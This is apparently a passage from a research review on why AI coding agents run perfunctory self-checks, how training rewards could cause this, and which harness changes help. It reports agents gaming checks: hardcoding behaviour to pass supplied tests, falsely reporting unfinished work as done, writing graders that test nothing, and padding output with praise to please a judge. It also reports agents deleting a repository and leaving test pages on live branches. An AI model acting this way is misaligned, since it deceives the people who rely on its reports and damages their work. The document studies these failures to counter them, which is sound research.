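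About 918 stages in FEATUREARC ended with a passing self-test but failed the hidden tests. About 538 of them came after a stage that had already failed, so an inherited error may explain much of what went wrong. In the other 380 or so, the agent started from the original project or from a stage that had passed. In 239 of these (63%), the agent's checks exercised every acceptance criterion but still missed the fault. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused 54.4% of the 239 failures, and a missed case or a partial implementation caused 24.3%.

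Wang and colleagues also checked whether the hidden tests were unfair. For 60 such stages, the first author looked at the first expectation that the agent's code had failed. Of these expectations, 34 were explicit in the specifications, 12 were implied by them, and 14 followed from the starting project. All 60 therefore had a visible basis, though only one person made these judgements.

Tests that also pass on the unedited code are probably the other leading pattern, at least for bug fixes. In Xu and Wu's replay, nearly half of GPT-5.6 Sol's passing checks also passed on the buggy code. That share counts individual checks, including those in successful runs, and comes from one model. The finite element study couldn't have found this pattern because each task asked for a new function, so there was no old version to test.

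Dismissed failures come next, at around one failure in seven. Late edits and loose assertions are rare in the finite element runs, and having no check is even rarer in most of the studies. Chen and colleagues counted five printed values for every assertion, but that ratio doesn't fit into this ranking because it describes the form of a check, not whether the check missed anything.

The ranking holds for agents from many developers, but some agents test more thoroughly than others. In FEATUREARC, the share of stages in which the checks covered every criterion ranged from 30.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 84.8% for GLM-5.3. Agents whose checks miss many criteria may gain most from covering more of the request. GLM-5.3 already covers most of it, but its passing self-tests were still wrong 41% of the time.

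### Crude checks that these counts leave out

File listings, string searches and port checks hardly appear in any of these results, but this is weak evidence about how often agents use them, because the counting rules leave most of them out. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* counts a test only if the agent calls a test runner or runs a Python script with assertions, so `grep -n "isleap" src/dates.py` would not count. Wang and colleagues used an automatic classifier that sorts an agent's commands into exploration, editing, testing, building and everything else. It would probably classify a search after an edit as exploration, because the search looks the same as one before the edit.

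FEATUREARC's label for the final check records only the strongest one, which hides any weaker checks. An agent that searched for a string and then ran the relevant tests, for example, counts under relevant tests. The label would be the best available guide to how often agents rely only on weaker checks, but Wang and colleagues report only its reliability, not how often each value occurred.

The benchmarks also give agents little reason to rely on crude checks. A finite element task calls for a function that returns numbers, so there is no file to find or server to contact. The coding tasks come from projects with test suites. In FEATUREARC, about 12% of stages ended without a clear result from a test command, and these would include any stage where the agent only searched for a string. In the chains of requests, at most 3% of submissions could have relied on a check other than a test runner.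 So where a project has tests, agents seldom rely on crude checks alone. An agent that edits a configuration file, cleans a table of data or prepares a document often has no test suite to run, and its only check may well be a file listing.

The counts for computer-use agents have the same gap. ParaGUI falsely reported success in 111 of its 125 failures, but Yu and colleagues labelled each case by the mistake behind it. A worker that never opened the saved file could have received the same label as one that opened the file and misread it.

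## Why training produces perfunctory checks

Agents almost always check their work before handing it in, but passing the last check is weak evidence that the work is right. Training may explain this, since it strengthens some ways of working and leaves others alone. The explanations below are inferred from how developers score and select training runs and from how the finished agents behave, not from experiments that trained the same agent under two rewards and compared how it checked its work.

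### What an outcome reward pays for

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent on tasks like the date parser, with a reward of 1 if all the hidden tests pass and 0 if any fails. The argument that this leads to weak checks has four premises:

1. The reward depends only on the code the agent delivers. Two runs that deliver the same parser earn the same reward, even if one tested 29 February 1900 and the other only printed the result for 15 March.
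2. A check changes no code. It can raise the reward only by revealing a fault that the agent then repairs.
3. A good check costs more than an empty one.
4. Training makes a behaviour more common to the extent that it raises the reward, after costs.

The third premise needs some defence, because a reward of 1 or 0 does not penalise effort. The penalty usually comes from limits on the run. Some of the finite element runs, for example, produced no gradable program because the agent had run out of tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the Institute of Foundation Models on six open language models, describes a similar problem during training. While the team trained a model to search the web, the share of runs cut off for length rose from 14.3% to 22.4%, and about 84% of the text in a run was tool output. When an agent is near such a limit, every extra test uses tokens it may need later.

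Developers sometimes also penalize steps directly. The same team penalized malformed and repeated tool calls. If such a penalty applied to rerunning a test command after an edit, it would discourage the easiest way to catch a late mistake.

Let p be the chance that the agent's draft is right, d the chance that a substantive check finds the fault in a wrong draft, and r the chance that the agent then repairs it. Let c and k be the costs of a substantive and a perfunctory check, in units of reward. An agent that runs no check earns p on average. One that runs a check that never finds anything earns p − k. One that runs a substantive check earns p + (1 − p)·d·r − c. The substantive check therefore pays better than the perfunctory one only if

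(1 − p)·d·r > c − k.

If p = 0.7, d = 0.4 and r = 0.5, the check raises the success rate by 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06. If the agent improves and p rises to 0.95, the same check adds only 0.01. Suppose that c is 0.03 and k is 0.005, so the substantive check must add more than 0.025 to be worth running. It is worth running at p = 0.7 but not at p = 0.95, and the break-even point is p = 0.875. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured c and k for a real training run in this form, and d and r surely vary from task to task.

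The illustration shows why better agents could have weaker incentives to check. Developers can counteract this by training on hard tasks. For one of its models, the K2 team removed reasoning problems that the starting model had solved in at least seven of eight attempts, which keeps 1 − p large. A model trained this way may still meet mostly easy tasks in use, but it will keep the habits that were rewarded on hard ones.

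### A small gain is hard to learn

Even when a more thorough check raises the success rate, the gain may be too small for training to reinforce the check reliably. Reinforcement learning estimates a behaviour's value from whether attempts succeed, and those outcomes vary a lot by chance. A developer would need about 440 attempts with each kind of check for a rise in success rate from 70% to 76% to equal two standard errors. A rise from 95% to 96% would take about 3,400 of each. Training is subject to the same noise, even though it doesn't run a significance test, and it adjusts thousands of other habits from the same attempts.

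GRPO neither reinforces nor discourages a habit that every attempt shares. Suppose all eight attempts in the earlier GRPO example end by printing "Date parsing works". That line gets a weight of +0.75 in the two successful attempts and −0.25 in the six failed ones, which adds up to zero. An agent that learned this empty print statement before reinforcement learning began would probably keep it, since the reward gives it no net penalty.

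A substantive check can also do harm. Hamdi's Kimi K3 runs and the *TDD-Agent* experiments both include agents that trusted the wrong one of two things, the test or the code. Let f be the chance that a check fails a right draft and h the chance that the agent then breaks the draft while trying to satisfy the check. The condition becomes

(1 − p)·d·r − p·f·h > c − k.

With f = 0.05 and h = 0.4, the loss is 0.014 at p = 0.7 and 0.019 at p = 0.95. The second loss exceeds the gain of 0.01, so the agent would do better to skip the check even if checking used no resources. Under that assumption, skipping is better whenever p is above about 0.91. An agent that writes poor tests and trusts them therefore has a reason to test less.

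However, the gain from checking can be much larger than in these examples. Luo and colleagues found that accuracy rose by 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one. About 69% of first solutions were wrong, and the checks caught about 61% of those. If checking produced the whole rise, the agents repaired about 60% of the faults they found (0.69 × 0.61 × 0.60 ≈ 0.25). A gain that large would justify almost any amount of extra work, so an outcome reward should favour those checks, and agents do run them.

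The argument applies best to the last check before submission, when one more test of the same kind will find few of the remaining faults. Suppose 56% of solutions are right at that point and another test would find 5% of the remaining faults. The gain is then 0.44 × 0.05 × 0.6, or about 0.013. A more useful last check would have to look for a different kind of fault, which takes more thought and usually more steps.

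### Why agents don't simply skip the check

The argument so far doesn't explain why agents run perfunctory checks instead of none. A perfunctory check takes a small effort k and repairs nothing, so an agent trained only on outcomes should skip it. Yet agents almost never skip checking altogether, so something must make a perfunctory check worth the effort.

Suppose that an agent earns a small bonus b for appearing to check. The perfunctory check then beats no check whenever b is greater than k. If the substantive check earns the same bonus, the comparison between the two kinds of check stays as it was. With b = 0.01 and the earlier values for everything else, the average rewards are:

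| What the agent does | Draft right 70% of the time | Draft right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.700 | 0.950 |
| Perfunctory check, no bonus | 0.695 | 0.945 |
| Perfunctory check with bonus | 0.705 | 0.955 |
| Substantive check, no bonus | 0.730 | 0.930 |
| Substantive check with bonus | 0.740 | 0.940 |
| Substantive check with bonus and false alarms | 0.726 | 0.921 |

The substantive check does best on the harder tasks in every version. On the easier tasks, the perfunctory check with a bonus does best, and the substantive check does worse than no check.

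Perfunctory and substantive checks may not receive the same bonus. A test that fails during a run leaves a visible sign of trouble, whereas an easy test leaves only passes. If whoever awards the bonus prefers the tidier record, the perfunctory check gets a larger bonus, and the substantive check has to lead to enough additional repairs to make up the difference.

A harness can create this bonus without the developer intending it if it rejects work until the agent has run something, as Hermes and the simpler harness in the finite element study do. An agent trained in such a harness has to run a check to finish, but an easy one is enough. Other possible sources are the recordings a model imitates and the judges that score its work.

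### Empty checks in the recordings

Keeping only the recorded runs whose final result passed is a poor way to remove bad checks.

Suppose a developer records 1,000 runs, half with a substantive check and half with a perfunctory one, and the draft is right 70% of the time. With the earlier numbers, 380 runs in the first group and 350 in the second succeed. The developer trains the model on only these 730 runs, and 48% of them contain a perfunctory check, down from 50% before selection. If the draft is right 95% of the time, the share falls only to 49.7%. The model learns to reproduce every step of those runs, including the empty test just before the closing message.

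The *K2-Horizon* team selected runs even less strictly. For most of its training on agent runs, it used all the recordings, with only occasional filtering for correctness, and then replayed the correct ones in a final phase. The team argues that unverified runs still teach useful behaviour, such as exploring a codebase, planning and recovering from errors. That is plausible, and the resulting models are strong for their size, but by the same reasoning, any runs that contain weak checking would teach that too.

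Every recording had to pass automatic checks of format and behaviour. For runs on data-science competitions, these covered conversation structure, tool-call consistency, reasoning content, repetition, leaked template text and length. A run that ended by printing an easy date could pass all of them.

A model readily picks up incidental features of its training recordings. In one large set of coding runs, the project folder was always at `/workspace`. The model later looked for `/workspace` on machines where the project was somewhere else, although nobody had rewarded it for looking there. On tasks that didn't name the folder, it needed twice as many commands, and its pass rate fell by 40%. The team fixed the problem by varying the folder's location and adding a step in which the agent checks where it is.

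The other result concerns terminals that stop responding. Late in training, the team added recordings made in a harness called Terminus-2, which keeps one terminal session open throughout a task. In these recordings, the agent waited in 70.1% of the turns that followed an unchanged screen. In terminal runs from an earlier stage, it waited in none of 446 such turns. Before the new recordings were added, 11.6% of the model's test runs contained a loop in which it sent one interrupt or exit command after another. Afterwards, fewer than 1% did. Imitation doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the model had begun to wait more during reinforcement learning, but it nearly removed a habit that reinforcement learning on other tasks had left in place.

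Both results make it likely that an agent will also copy the way work is checked in its training examples, though neither is about tests. Testing this directly would require counting the perfunctory checks in the recordings and then in the trained model's work.

Some training documents show no checks at all. The team turned about 21 million accepted code changes from GitHub into texts that read like an agent's session, with a task, the relevant files, and a series of thoughts that each lead to an edit. A language model wrote the thoughts after seeing the finished change. The resulting 14.6 million documents contain 181 billion tokens, more than twice as many as there are in the 2.3 million recorded coding runs that the team made from similar changes. Every edit in these documents is one that people eventually accepted, so the documents never show an agent discovering that its first attempt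 was wrong. If they affect checking at all, they probably make it seem less necessary. The recorded coding runs partly offset this, because many of their instructions asked the agent to verify its work.

A technique that the team reserved for its hardest tasks has a subtler version of the same problem. An adviser model that could see the reference solution and the hidden tests found the agent's mistakes and inserted hints into its reasoning, without giving away the answer. This raised the share of tasks with a successful recording from 54% to 73%. In those recordings, the agent seems to suspect the right fault unprompted. A model that imitates them may learn to doubt its own work, which would be valuable, but it may also learn to rely on hunches when it should run a test. It won't have an adviser with the answers when it works for a user.

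Passing the final tests doesn't show that the agent found its answer properly either. A GPT-5.6 Sol judge read 500 passing runs by the largest K2-Horizon model on a benchmark of terminal tasks and flagged 24 of them (4.8%) as exploits. In five of these, the agent had used correct answers visible in the task's own files to build or check its solution. A developer who kept every passing run for training would keep these five too, and their checks would look very effective.

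### Judges that reward signs of success

When no program can score a result, developers often use a language model as the judge. If the judge gives higher scores for signs of success, the agent receives the bonus b.

The clearest case of a model learning this comes from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by the Qwen team on models that simulate an agent's surroundings. Given an agent's command, the simulator predicts what a terminal, website or phone would show. During reinforcement learning, a judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The simulator learned to raise its scores without becoming more accurate by adding praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and repeating key terms from the judge's instructions.

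The simulator writes tool output itself, which a coding agent normally can't do. But a coding agent can get the same kind of sentence into real tool output by printing it, as `print("Date parsing works")` does in the two-line check from the first date example. A judge skimming the run sees the sentence in the terminal, where it looks like evidence.

The Qwen team used three remedies. It combined the judge's scores, at nine parts to one, with scores from programs that check whether a prediction is correct. It told the judge to compare predictable content exactly with the real output, so that praise there earned nothing. It also showed the judge only the predicted output, without the model's reasoning. Praise can't affect the programs' scores, so they reward accuracy, though they don't penalise praise that accompanies a correct prediction. A developer training a coding agent could apply the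 same idea by having a program rerun the agent's tests on faulty code instead of having a judge read the tests' output.

Yang and colleagues cite the Qwen result as a warning that training on a judge's feedback may reinforce unsupported claims of success. They also mention an assistant trained with the SALMON method, which learned to add remarks praising its own answers until its developers added a rule against judging its own performance. Such tactics don't always work. In an experiment they cite, fixed persuasive replies with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a GPT-4 model, though more carefully structured attacks did better. An empty self-test is more convincing than a fixed reply because it comes with real work on the right task.

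This explanation is stronger when the judge reads the agent's whole account than when it sees only the files or the final answer. In the computer-use experiments by Sun and colleagues, the judge read the whole account, and its verdicts depended partly on the agent's narrative. The *K2-Horizon* team trained a model on office work with a judge that compared the submitted files with the task's criteria, so a check that the agent ran along the way could influence the judge only through those files. In web search, the judge only compared the final answer with the correct one.

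### Graders that agents write

Training a coding agent takes thousands of tasks, each with its own environment and tests. Developers increasingly use other agents to build these tasks, and those agents also write perfunctory checks.

The *K2-Horizon* team made training tasks from accepted code changes. An agent built on a Qwen model set up each project and wrote the script that would grade solutions, in at most 16 turns. The team accepted a task only if the script failed on the original code and passed once the reference fix was in place. This is the standard protection against an empty test, but it was not enough. The building agent often found ways to tell the two versions apart without testing anything, and the team had to add filters for scripts that:

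- checked only that the files from the fix existed
- searched for text in the reference fix
- used `git diff`, which lists changes to the code, as the source of the right answer
- discarded the exit code of the test command

The building agent got around these filters with inline scripts and custom commands. The team then added a language model that reads each script and a record of its execution. The model checks that the script calls a recognised test runner, that its result comes from real assertions, and that it gives different results on the original and the fixed code. About 64,000 tasks passed validation, and the team used the 38,000 that it rated high quality. The team rejected tasks for many other reasons, such as missing packages, so the other 26,000 or so did not all have empty graders.

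The behaviour fits the reward argument, although the building agent was following instructions and not learning from a reward. It had to pass a gate in few turns. Checking that a file exists takes one turn, while getting a real test suite to run in an unfamiliar project can take many.

An undetected empty grader also changes what the agent learns in training. Suppose the grader for the date parser passes any solution that changes `src/dates.py`. The half-right edit and the correct one then both earn a reward of 1. In the formula, p becomes the chance of satisfying the grader, which is now close to 1, so a test for 29 February 1900 has no value. `git diff` becomes the best check available because it predicts the reward perfectly. An agent trained on many such tasks would have good reason to conclude that work is finished once the file has changed.

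A grader that does check the answer can also be wrong. In a separate project, the same team had coding agents turn science problems into 9,220 training tasks. Sometimes the reference solution and the grader used the same wrong formula, so the reference passed and every correct answer failed. This was the most common reason a task wrongly appeared impossible. Training on such a task would punish an agent for checking its formula properly. The team then barred the solution and the grader from sharing any code for deriving the answer, and added a check that substituted the answer back into the original problem. It also tested each grader with empty, wrong, malformed and partly correct answers, all of which had to score zero. These rules would work just as well for an agent testing its own code.

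The team caught these faults because it looked for them, so its models may have learned little from empty graders. The evidence shows that the risk exists when agents write graders, but it doesn't show how many empty graders remain in other developers' training tasks.

### What agents do when someone supplies the check

If training teaches agents to satisfy whatever scores them, an agent should behave differently once it has a scoring program to run. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) examined this at Microsoft in *Building to the Test*. They gave two agents a working data table written with React and asked them to rebuild it as a reusable library for Angular, another toolkit for building web pages. Both agents used GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5. The researchers scored the results with 222 tests that operate the table in a browser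 as a user would.

Each agent did the task three times under each of three conditions. In the first, it had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run the tests and see by name which ones passed, but it could not read their code. The instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". The third dropped that warning and some other guidance. Ma and colleagues then examined four parts of each library, such as sorting and column resizing, to see whether the demonstration page used the library or had its own copy of the behaviour.

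| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7: tests passed | GPT-5.5: tests passed | Runs with part of the library unused or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Tests available, with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 6 |
| Tests available, without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 221, 221 | 5 of 6 |

Without the tests, the agents built real libraries that lacked 33 to 74 of the 222 behaviours. Their unit tests called pieces of code directly, so they didn't check what happens when a user clicks and drags. In five of the six runs, the agent never considered testing in a browser. In the other, Claude considered it but decided that "the unit tests cover the logic".

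With the tests, the scores were nearly perfect, but in seven of the twelve runs the agent had written some of the behaviour directly into the demonstration page. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. When they disabled column resizing in one GPT-5.5 library, all 29 resizing tests still passed, because the page never used that code. When they did the same to a Claude library that the page did use, 12 of the 29 tests failed. One GPT-5.5 run delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, and reported the work as done.

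Ma and colleagues point out that the tests were fair, since a correct library would pass all of them. The agents passed them and still failed to deliver what the user had asked for. The supplied tests also replaced the agents' own. Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files in each run without the supplied tests and none in any of its six runs with them. Relying on 222 good tests is sensible up to a point, but none of them could show whether the library worked outside the demonstration page. Building a small second page that used only the library would have shown this.

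The reward argument predicts this result for agents trained to pass a fixed set of tests. But the study covers one task and 18 runs, and the agents differed clearly. With the tests available, GPT-5.5 left part of the library unused or missing in five of its six runs, and Claude did so in two. In its other run, GPT-5.5 never ran the tests, built a proper library and passed 161 of the tests. Ma and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour came from training with test-based rewards or has a deeper source.

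### The case that agents can't do better

Agents may instead check badly because they don't know how to check well or lack the information they need. If so, changing their incentives wouldn't help much until the models improved.

When Hamdi and colleagues scored models on writing tests, Claude Fable 5.1 fell short on half its tests even though it was the best at writing programs, so testing seems to be a separate skill from coding. A model can't look diligent with little effort in such a comparison.

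Sometimes every attempt at a task fails because of the same misunderstanding. On one of the science tasks in *K2-Horizon*, an agent failed all four attempts because it converted a value from GPa⁻¹ to TPa⁻¹ by dividing by 1,000 instead of multiplying. A second calculation based on the same belief would have given the same wrong answer. *K2-Horizon* also describes tasks where every attempt misread the same clause, and treats this as a sign that the instruction was ambiguous. In those cases the agent lacked information that a better test wouldn't have supplied.

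Missing information explains less of the results on larger coding tasks, because every expectation that agents missed in the FEATUREARC review had a visible basis.

Ma and colleagues weigh the same two readings. In some of their runs, the agent's notes show that it was aiming at the tests, which suggests that it knew the difference between passing them and doing the task. In one run, for example, GPT-5.5 planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". But agents also described finished libraries that they hadn't built, which suggests that they couldn't tell the difference. The agents could run tests, and one ran the supplied suite 114 times, but they didn't choose a suitable test of their own. That choice may take judgement that they lack, or their training may never have rewarded it.

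The comparison by Chen and colleagues fits the reward argument somewhat better. On the same 500 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files in 83.6% of its runs and solved 74.4% of the tasks, while GPT-5.2 wrote them in 2.4% and solved 71.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. If models with such different habits can have such similar success rates, rewarding success does little to favor one habit over another. The habits would then depend on something else, such as the recordings each developer used. GPT-5.2 may have checked its work in ways that a count of test files misses, but the researchers' experiment with different prompts supports the same conclusion.

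Weak rewards for testing and poor testing skill also reinforce each other. An agent that is bad at testing has a low d, the chance that a check finds a fault, so it gets little reward for testing. It then has little incentive to test seriously, and d stays low. A developer who improved only the reward might get more tests of the same poor quality, and an agent taught only the skill might seldom use it.

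### How to separate the causes

Reinforcement learning can quickly remove a habit that developers penalise directly. When the *K2-Horizon* team trained a model on office work, 32.2% of its runs at first contained a malformed tool call or a call to a tool that didn't exist. The team penalised these calls, and the share fell to 0.10%, with nearly all of the drop in the first 30 steps of training. Tests that can't fail are harder to penalise, because they are harder for a program to detect than malformed calls.

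The team also measured how often the agent checked its work on a benchmark of terminal tasks, counting actions such as running a test suite, comparing files or sending a request to the agent's own service. Between the middle of training and the released model, the share of turns spent on these checks fell from 17.4% to 11.7%, while the pass rate rose from 37.8% to 70.2%. The average run also shortened from 43.6 to 24.9 turns, so checks per run fell from roughly eight to three. This fits the reward argument, under which checking should decline as p rises.

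The fall could have other causes. The final stage of training was imitation, not reinforcement learning, and a capable agent may need fewer attempts. The team cautions that checking less often "need not mean checking less carefully". Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 spent a similar share of their turns on checks, 10.4% and 11.8%, and passed more tasks than the released model. The count measures how often the agent checked, not whether its checks could have failed, so it can't show whether the checks became more perfunctory.

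To test directly whether incentives cause perfunctory checks, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same tasks, rewarding one only for passing the hidden tests and the other also for writing tests that reject faulty versions of the program. They would then give both copies new tasks and run their self-tests on right and wrong solutions to get the two pass rates that define a perfunctory check. If the second copy wrote better tests, incentives would be at least part of the cause. A third copy that practised only test-writing, as a separate exercise, would help show how much of the difference was skill. Researchers could also learn when weak checks appear without new training, by measuring the same pass rates on the intermediate versions of the K2-Horizon models, which the K2-Horizon team has released for every stage of training.

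## What happens when agents are told, forced or helped to check

Researchers can investigate why a model checks badly by changing its instructions or harness, which takes far fewer resources than retraining and leaves the model's abilities the same. If a small change improves the checks, the model already had the skill and wasn't using it. If the change does nothing, the cause remains open, because the model may lack the skill or the researchers may have asked for the wrong thing.

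### Telling agents to write more tests, or fewer

Chen and colleagues took four models with public recordings on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and ran them again on the same tasks with different instructions about writing tests. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file that runs. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner already wrote test files on most tasks, so the researchers removed the advice to test edge cases and told these two models not to write any new test files or scripts.

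| Model | New instruction | Tasks where the model started or stopped writing test files as told | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write a test file | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write a test file | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | write none | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | write none | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

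None of the differences in solved tasks is statistically significant. In the most striking case, GPT-5.2 went from writing test files on 12 tasks to writing them on 478, but solved the same number of tasks.

The experiment shows that a model will readily write test files on request, but that having more of them doesn't lead to many more solved tasks. It provides little evidence about the tests' quality, because it counted the files without measuring whether they could have caught a wrong fix. A file that prints the result for 15 March would satisfy the instruction given to GPT-5.2, and printed values outnumbered assertions in the original recordings.

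The models told not to write test files could still run the project's own tests or type a quick check into the command line. The comparison therefore measures the effect of writing test files, not of checking in general.

The experiment can't rule out a modest loss either. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the 95% interval for the change runs from 6.4 percentage points worse to 1.2 better, and the lower end would mean 32 fewer solved tasks. Each model ran each task only once under each prompt, and some of the recordings used a different release of the harness. GPT-5.2 solved 27 tasks that it had failed under the old prompt and failed 27 that it had solved. Without a repeat run under the old prompt, we can't tell how much of that is ordinary variation.

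DeepSeek's test files may have helped somewhat. On the 373 tasks where it stopped writing them, it lost 49 solved tasks and gained 28. But on the 54 tasks where it wrote no test file in either run, it gained 11 and lost 3, so part of both shifts is probably chance.

### Telling agents what to check

An instruction can also describe how to check well. Zhang and colleagues told agents to run the finished work through its intended interface, inspect the output and fix any defects they saw. They compared this approach with 16 other ways of organising checks, using seven models on 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench and a selection from SWE-bench Verified, with three attempts per task.

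Putting the instruction in the system prompt, which holds the harness's standing instructions, raised the share of solved tasks by 3.3 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and 3.9 on SWE-bench Verified. Putting it at the end of the user's request changed the share by +1.2 and −1.1 points, respectively. Each average comes from at most about 650 runs, so differences of two or three points could easily be chance, and any benefit from the instruction is small.

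Reminders during the work had similar effects. A system message after each edit added 3.5 and 3.6 points. The reminders clearly changed what agents did next. After reminders worded as user messages, agents ran a command within two turns 90–97% of the time on Terminal-Bench, but these commands sometimes failed to check everything the task required. On a task about making a query faster, DeepSeek V4 Flash confirmed that the new query gave the same output but missed that it also had to meet a time limit.

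Telling an agent to check more can also lead it to damage correct work. One task involved a server that automatically publishes new code when someone pushes it. Qwen3.7-Max checked the published pages both with and without the instruction to check more. With the instruction, it deleted the code repository to prepare for another test, which also removed the script that did the publishing. It tried to rebuild everything but failed the task, which it had passed without the instruction.

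### Requiring a successful run

A harness can go further and reject work that the agent hasn't tested. The simpler harness that Hamdi and colleagues used for finite element programs rejects a submission if the latest run didn't end with exit code zero, and gives the agent the reason.

The rule covers the run, but the agent submits its code in a separate action. Each run starts in a fresh sandbox and leaves no files behind, so the agent has to write its function out again when it submits, and it can change a formula in the process. After a failing test, the agent could also satisfy the rule by running `print("done")`, which would make the latest exit code zero.

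Agents left late edits untested in 14 of this harness's 146 wrong submissions, compared with 1 of 103 in OpenHands. Files persist between steps in OpenHands, so an agent can test the file it delivers. The difference is probably because agents in this harness have to write the function out again, and the exit-code rule doesn't catch the untested edits.

The agent had changed a test, or its reading of the result, in 12% of the wrong submissions from the simpler harness and 13% of those from OpenHands, so there is no sign that this rule led agents to alter failing tests.

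The rule did not make submissions more trustworthy either. Subtracting the failures from the totals gives 355 correct programs out of 501 submissions (71%) in the simpler harness and 322 out of 425 (76%) in OpenHands. This comparison somewhat favors OpenHands, because many more of its runs hit a token or time limit without submitting anything, probably on the harder tasks.

The harness could easily close this gap by saving the agent's tests and running them on the exact text that the agent submits. That would catch many late edits, but the tests would be as weak as before.

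### Refusing the first attempt to finish

Another way to force checking is to reject the agent's claim that it has finished and tell it to keep working, whether or not anything is wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested three versions of this, which raised the share of solved tasks by 2.1 to 6.0 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and by 4.1 to 6.2 on SWE-bench Verified. Just asking the agent to inspect its changes added less than one point on either benchmark.

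One of the successes is good evidence that the model already had the skill to find its mistake. MiniMax-M2.5 had written a pattern for finding dates in log files. After the harness refused its result, the model found that the pattern missed dates that came before the IP address on a line, corrected this and passed. The refusal contained no information about the fault, so the model could have found it without help. The researchers picked this one case to illustrate a useful repair, so it can't show how often models have an unused ability of this kind.

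The method is expensive because the harness also refuses work that is already correct. Agents typically took 12 to 19 more steps after a refusal on Terminal-Bench, and the runs cost 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as normal ones. Agents can also make new mistakes during the extra work. When asked to recheck a deployment before finishing, Kimi-K2.7-Code pushed test pages to the live branches and left them there, which failed the task. Zhang and colleagues advise against making agents recheck their own work at the end because the gains are small relative to the cost.

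### Teaching a model to check its own drafts

Luo and colleagues changed the model instead. Their harness never asks agents to verify a finished solution, but the agents nearly always did, so the researchers looked for the weakness in later steps. Agents repaired only 49.4% of the faults that their first round of checks exposed. Those repairs are too few to explain all the improvement from first to final solutions, so some of it probably came from fixing faults that agents noticed later.

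Repair rates ranged from 24% for Qwen3.5-9B to 76% for GLM-5.2. The models ranked differently on detection. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B detected 72% of its wrong drafts and GPT-5.5 only 50%, presumably because GPT-5.5's remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

To improve both, the researchers let a small student model work on a task until it had a complete draft. A stronger teacher model, GLM-5.2, then took over in the same terminal, checked the draft and repaired it. The researchers kept the runs that passed the official tests and trained the student to imitate only the teacher's part. They call this Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation. Each student learned from about 7,500 such runs.

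The teacher, but not the student, received written guidance on how to check. Its main instructions were to:

- work out from the original task what the result must do, and give no weight to an earlier statement that the task is complete
- accept only evidence that came after the last relevant change and concerned the real final work
- decide, for each new check, which observation would distinguish a pass from a failure
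- rely on a file's existence, a successful import or an open port only when a more direct test is impossible
- find out whether a failure lies in the work or in the check before changing the work

The guidance also contains the rule that "A check must not derive the expected result from the implementation being checked." The researchers deleted the guidance from the recordings before training, so the student would learn to check this way without a prompt.

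For comparison, they trained copies of the same students on recordings in which the teacher had done the entire task.

| Student model | Terminal-Bench: untrained | Terminal-Bench: teacher did the whole task | Terminal-Bench: teacher checked student's draft | SWE-bench Verified: untrained | SWE-bench Verified: teacher did the whole task | SWE-bench Verified: teacher checked student's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
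| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

Training on checks of the student's own drafts worked best on Terminal-Bench for all three models. It also avoided the large losses on SWE-bench Verified, a kind of task that wasn't in the training set. In a further experiment, the 9B model solved 33.3% of tasks after learning from checks of its own drafts and 29.2% after learning from checks of the teacher's drafts. A model apparently learns more about checking from the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, although the results varied by a couple of points from run to run.

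The trained students scored 12.7 points higher on average than the untrained ones. Better first drafts accounted for 5.5 points of that gain, so better checking can't explain all of it. The other 7.2 points came from what happened after the draft. The researchers counted how many wrong drafts ended up right, which doesn't show whether the students had become better at detecting faults or at repairing them.

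It is also unclear whether the students needed training, because the researchers never gave the written guidance directly to an untrained student to see if it could already check this way. The recordings may still contain some empty checks, since the researchers selected them only by whether the final result passed. The guidance to the teacher should have made such checks rarer than in ordinary recordings.

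### Giving the check to another agent

The other approach is to have a separate critic check the work. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the critic starts with an empty history when the agent judges the task finished. It receives the task and the agent's changes, and in some setups the agent's full trajectory. It can run its own checks but can't alter the work. It sends its findings to the agent, which makes the repairs. The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, a cheap model.

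| What the harness does | Gain on Terminal-Bench (points) | Gain on SWE-bench Verified (points) | Cost compared with no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives instructions at the start | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.9 to 1.1 times |
| Sends reminders during the work | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.9 to 1.1 times |
| Refuses the first attempt to finish | 2.1 to 6.0 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.5 to 1.8 times |
| Calls in a separate critic | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.0 to 1.3 times |

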